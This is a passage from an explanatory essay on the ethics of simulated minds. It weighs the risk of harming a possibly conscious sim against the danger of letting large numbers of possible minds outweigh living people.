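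If we are sims, there may be fewer other conscious beings than we think. Chalmers accepts that simulators might save money by simulating only the Earth, with patterns of light for the stars. *Let's Hope We're Not Living in a Simulation* expresses doubt that the simplicity of a large simulation is enough to rule out a smaller one, perhaps the size of a city. A very cheap simulation might run one brain in full and generate only appropriate replies for everyone else.

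### What to do while we don't know

The engineers have to decide how to treat Nora before philosophers agree about whether she is conscious. Suppose they want to test a painkiller by first giving her an hour of severe pain on each of ten machines. If there is a ten per cent chance that she is conscious, and Bostrom is right that each duplicate would have its own experience, they are taking a one-in-ten risk of causing ten hours of severe pain. If they cancel the experiment and she feels nothing, they have lost some data. If they go ahead and she is conscious, they will find it hard to discover their mistake, because they have already decided to ignore the complaints that would be a reason to stop if she were a human being.

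However, caution can also do harm. 80,000 Hours describes a runaway trolley that will kill one conscious human being unless you divert it towards five humanlike zombies, which feel nothing. Many people think you should divert it. But if you wrongly believed the zombies were conscious, you would let the human being die to save them.

Simply multiplying the number of sims by the probability that they are conscious can give worse results. Eleven copies of Nora, each with a ten per cent chance of being conscious, would count as 1.1 conscious people and outweigh a living woman. Anyone with a large enough computer could run enough sims to outweigh a city. The same reasoning would give moral weight to a novelist's characters if there were enough of them, however unlikely they were to be conscious.

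This is a good reason not to sacrifice living people for the sake of large numbers of possible minds. It is a much weaker reason to torture Nora for data, because leaving her alone doesn't require anyone to die. The engineers can also avoid most of these conflicts by not starting the program. Nobody loses anything if they never run Nora, whereas Simone might lose her only chance of survival if they refused to upload her when she was dying.
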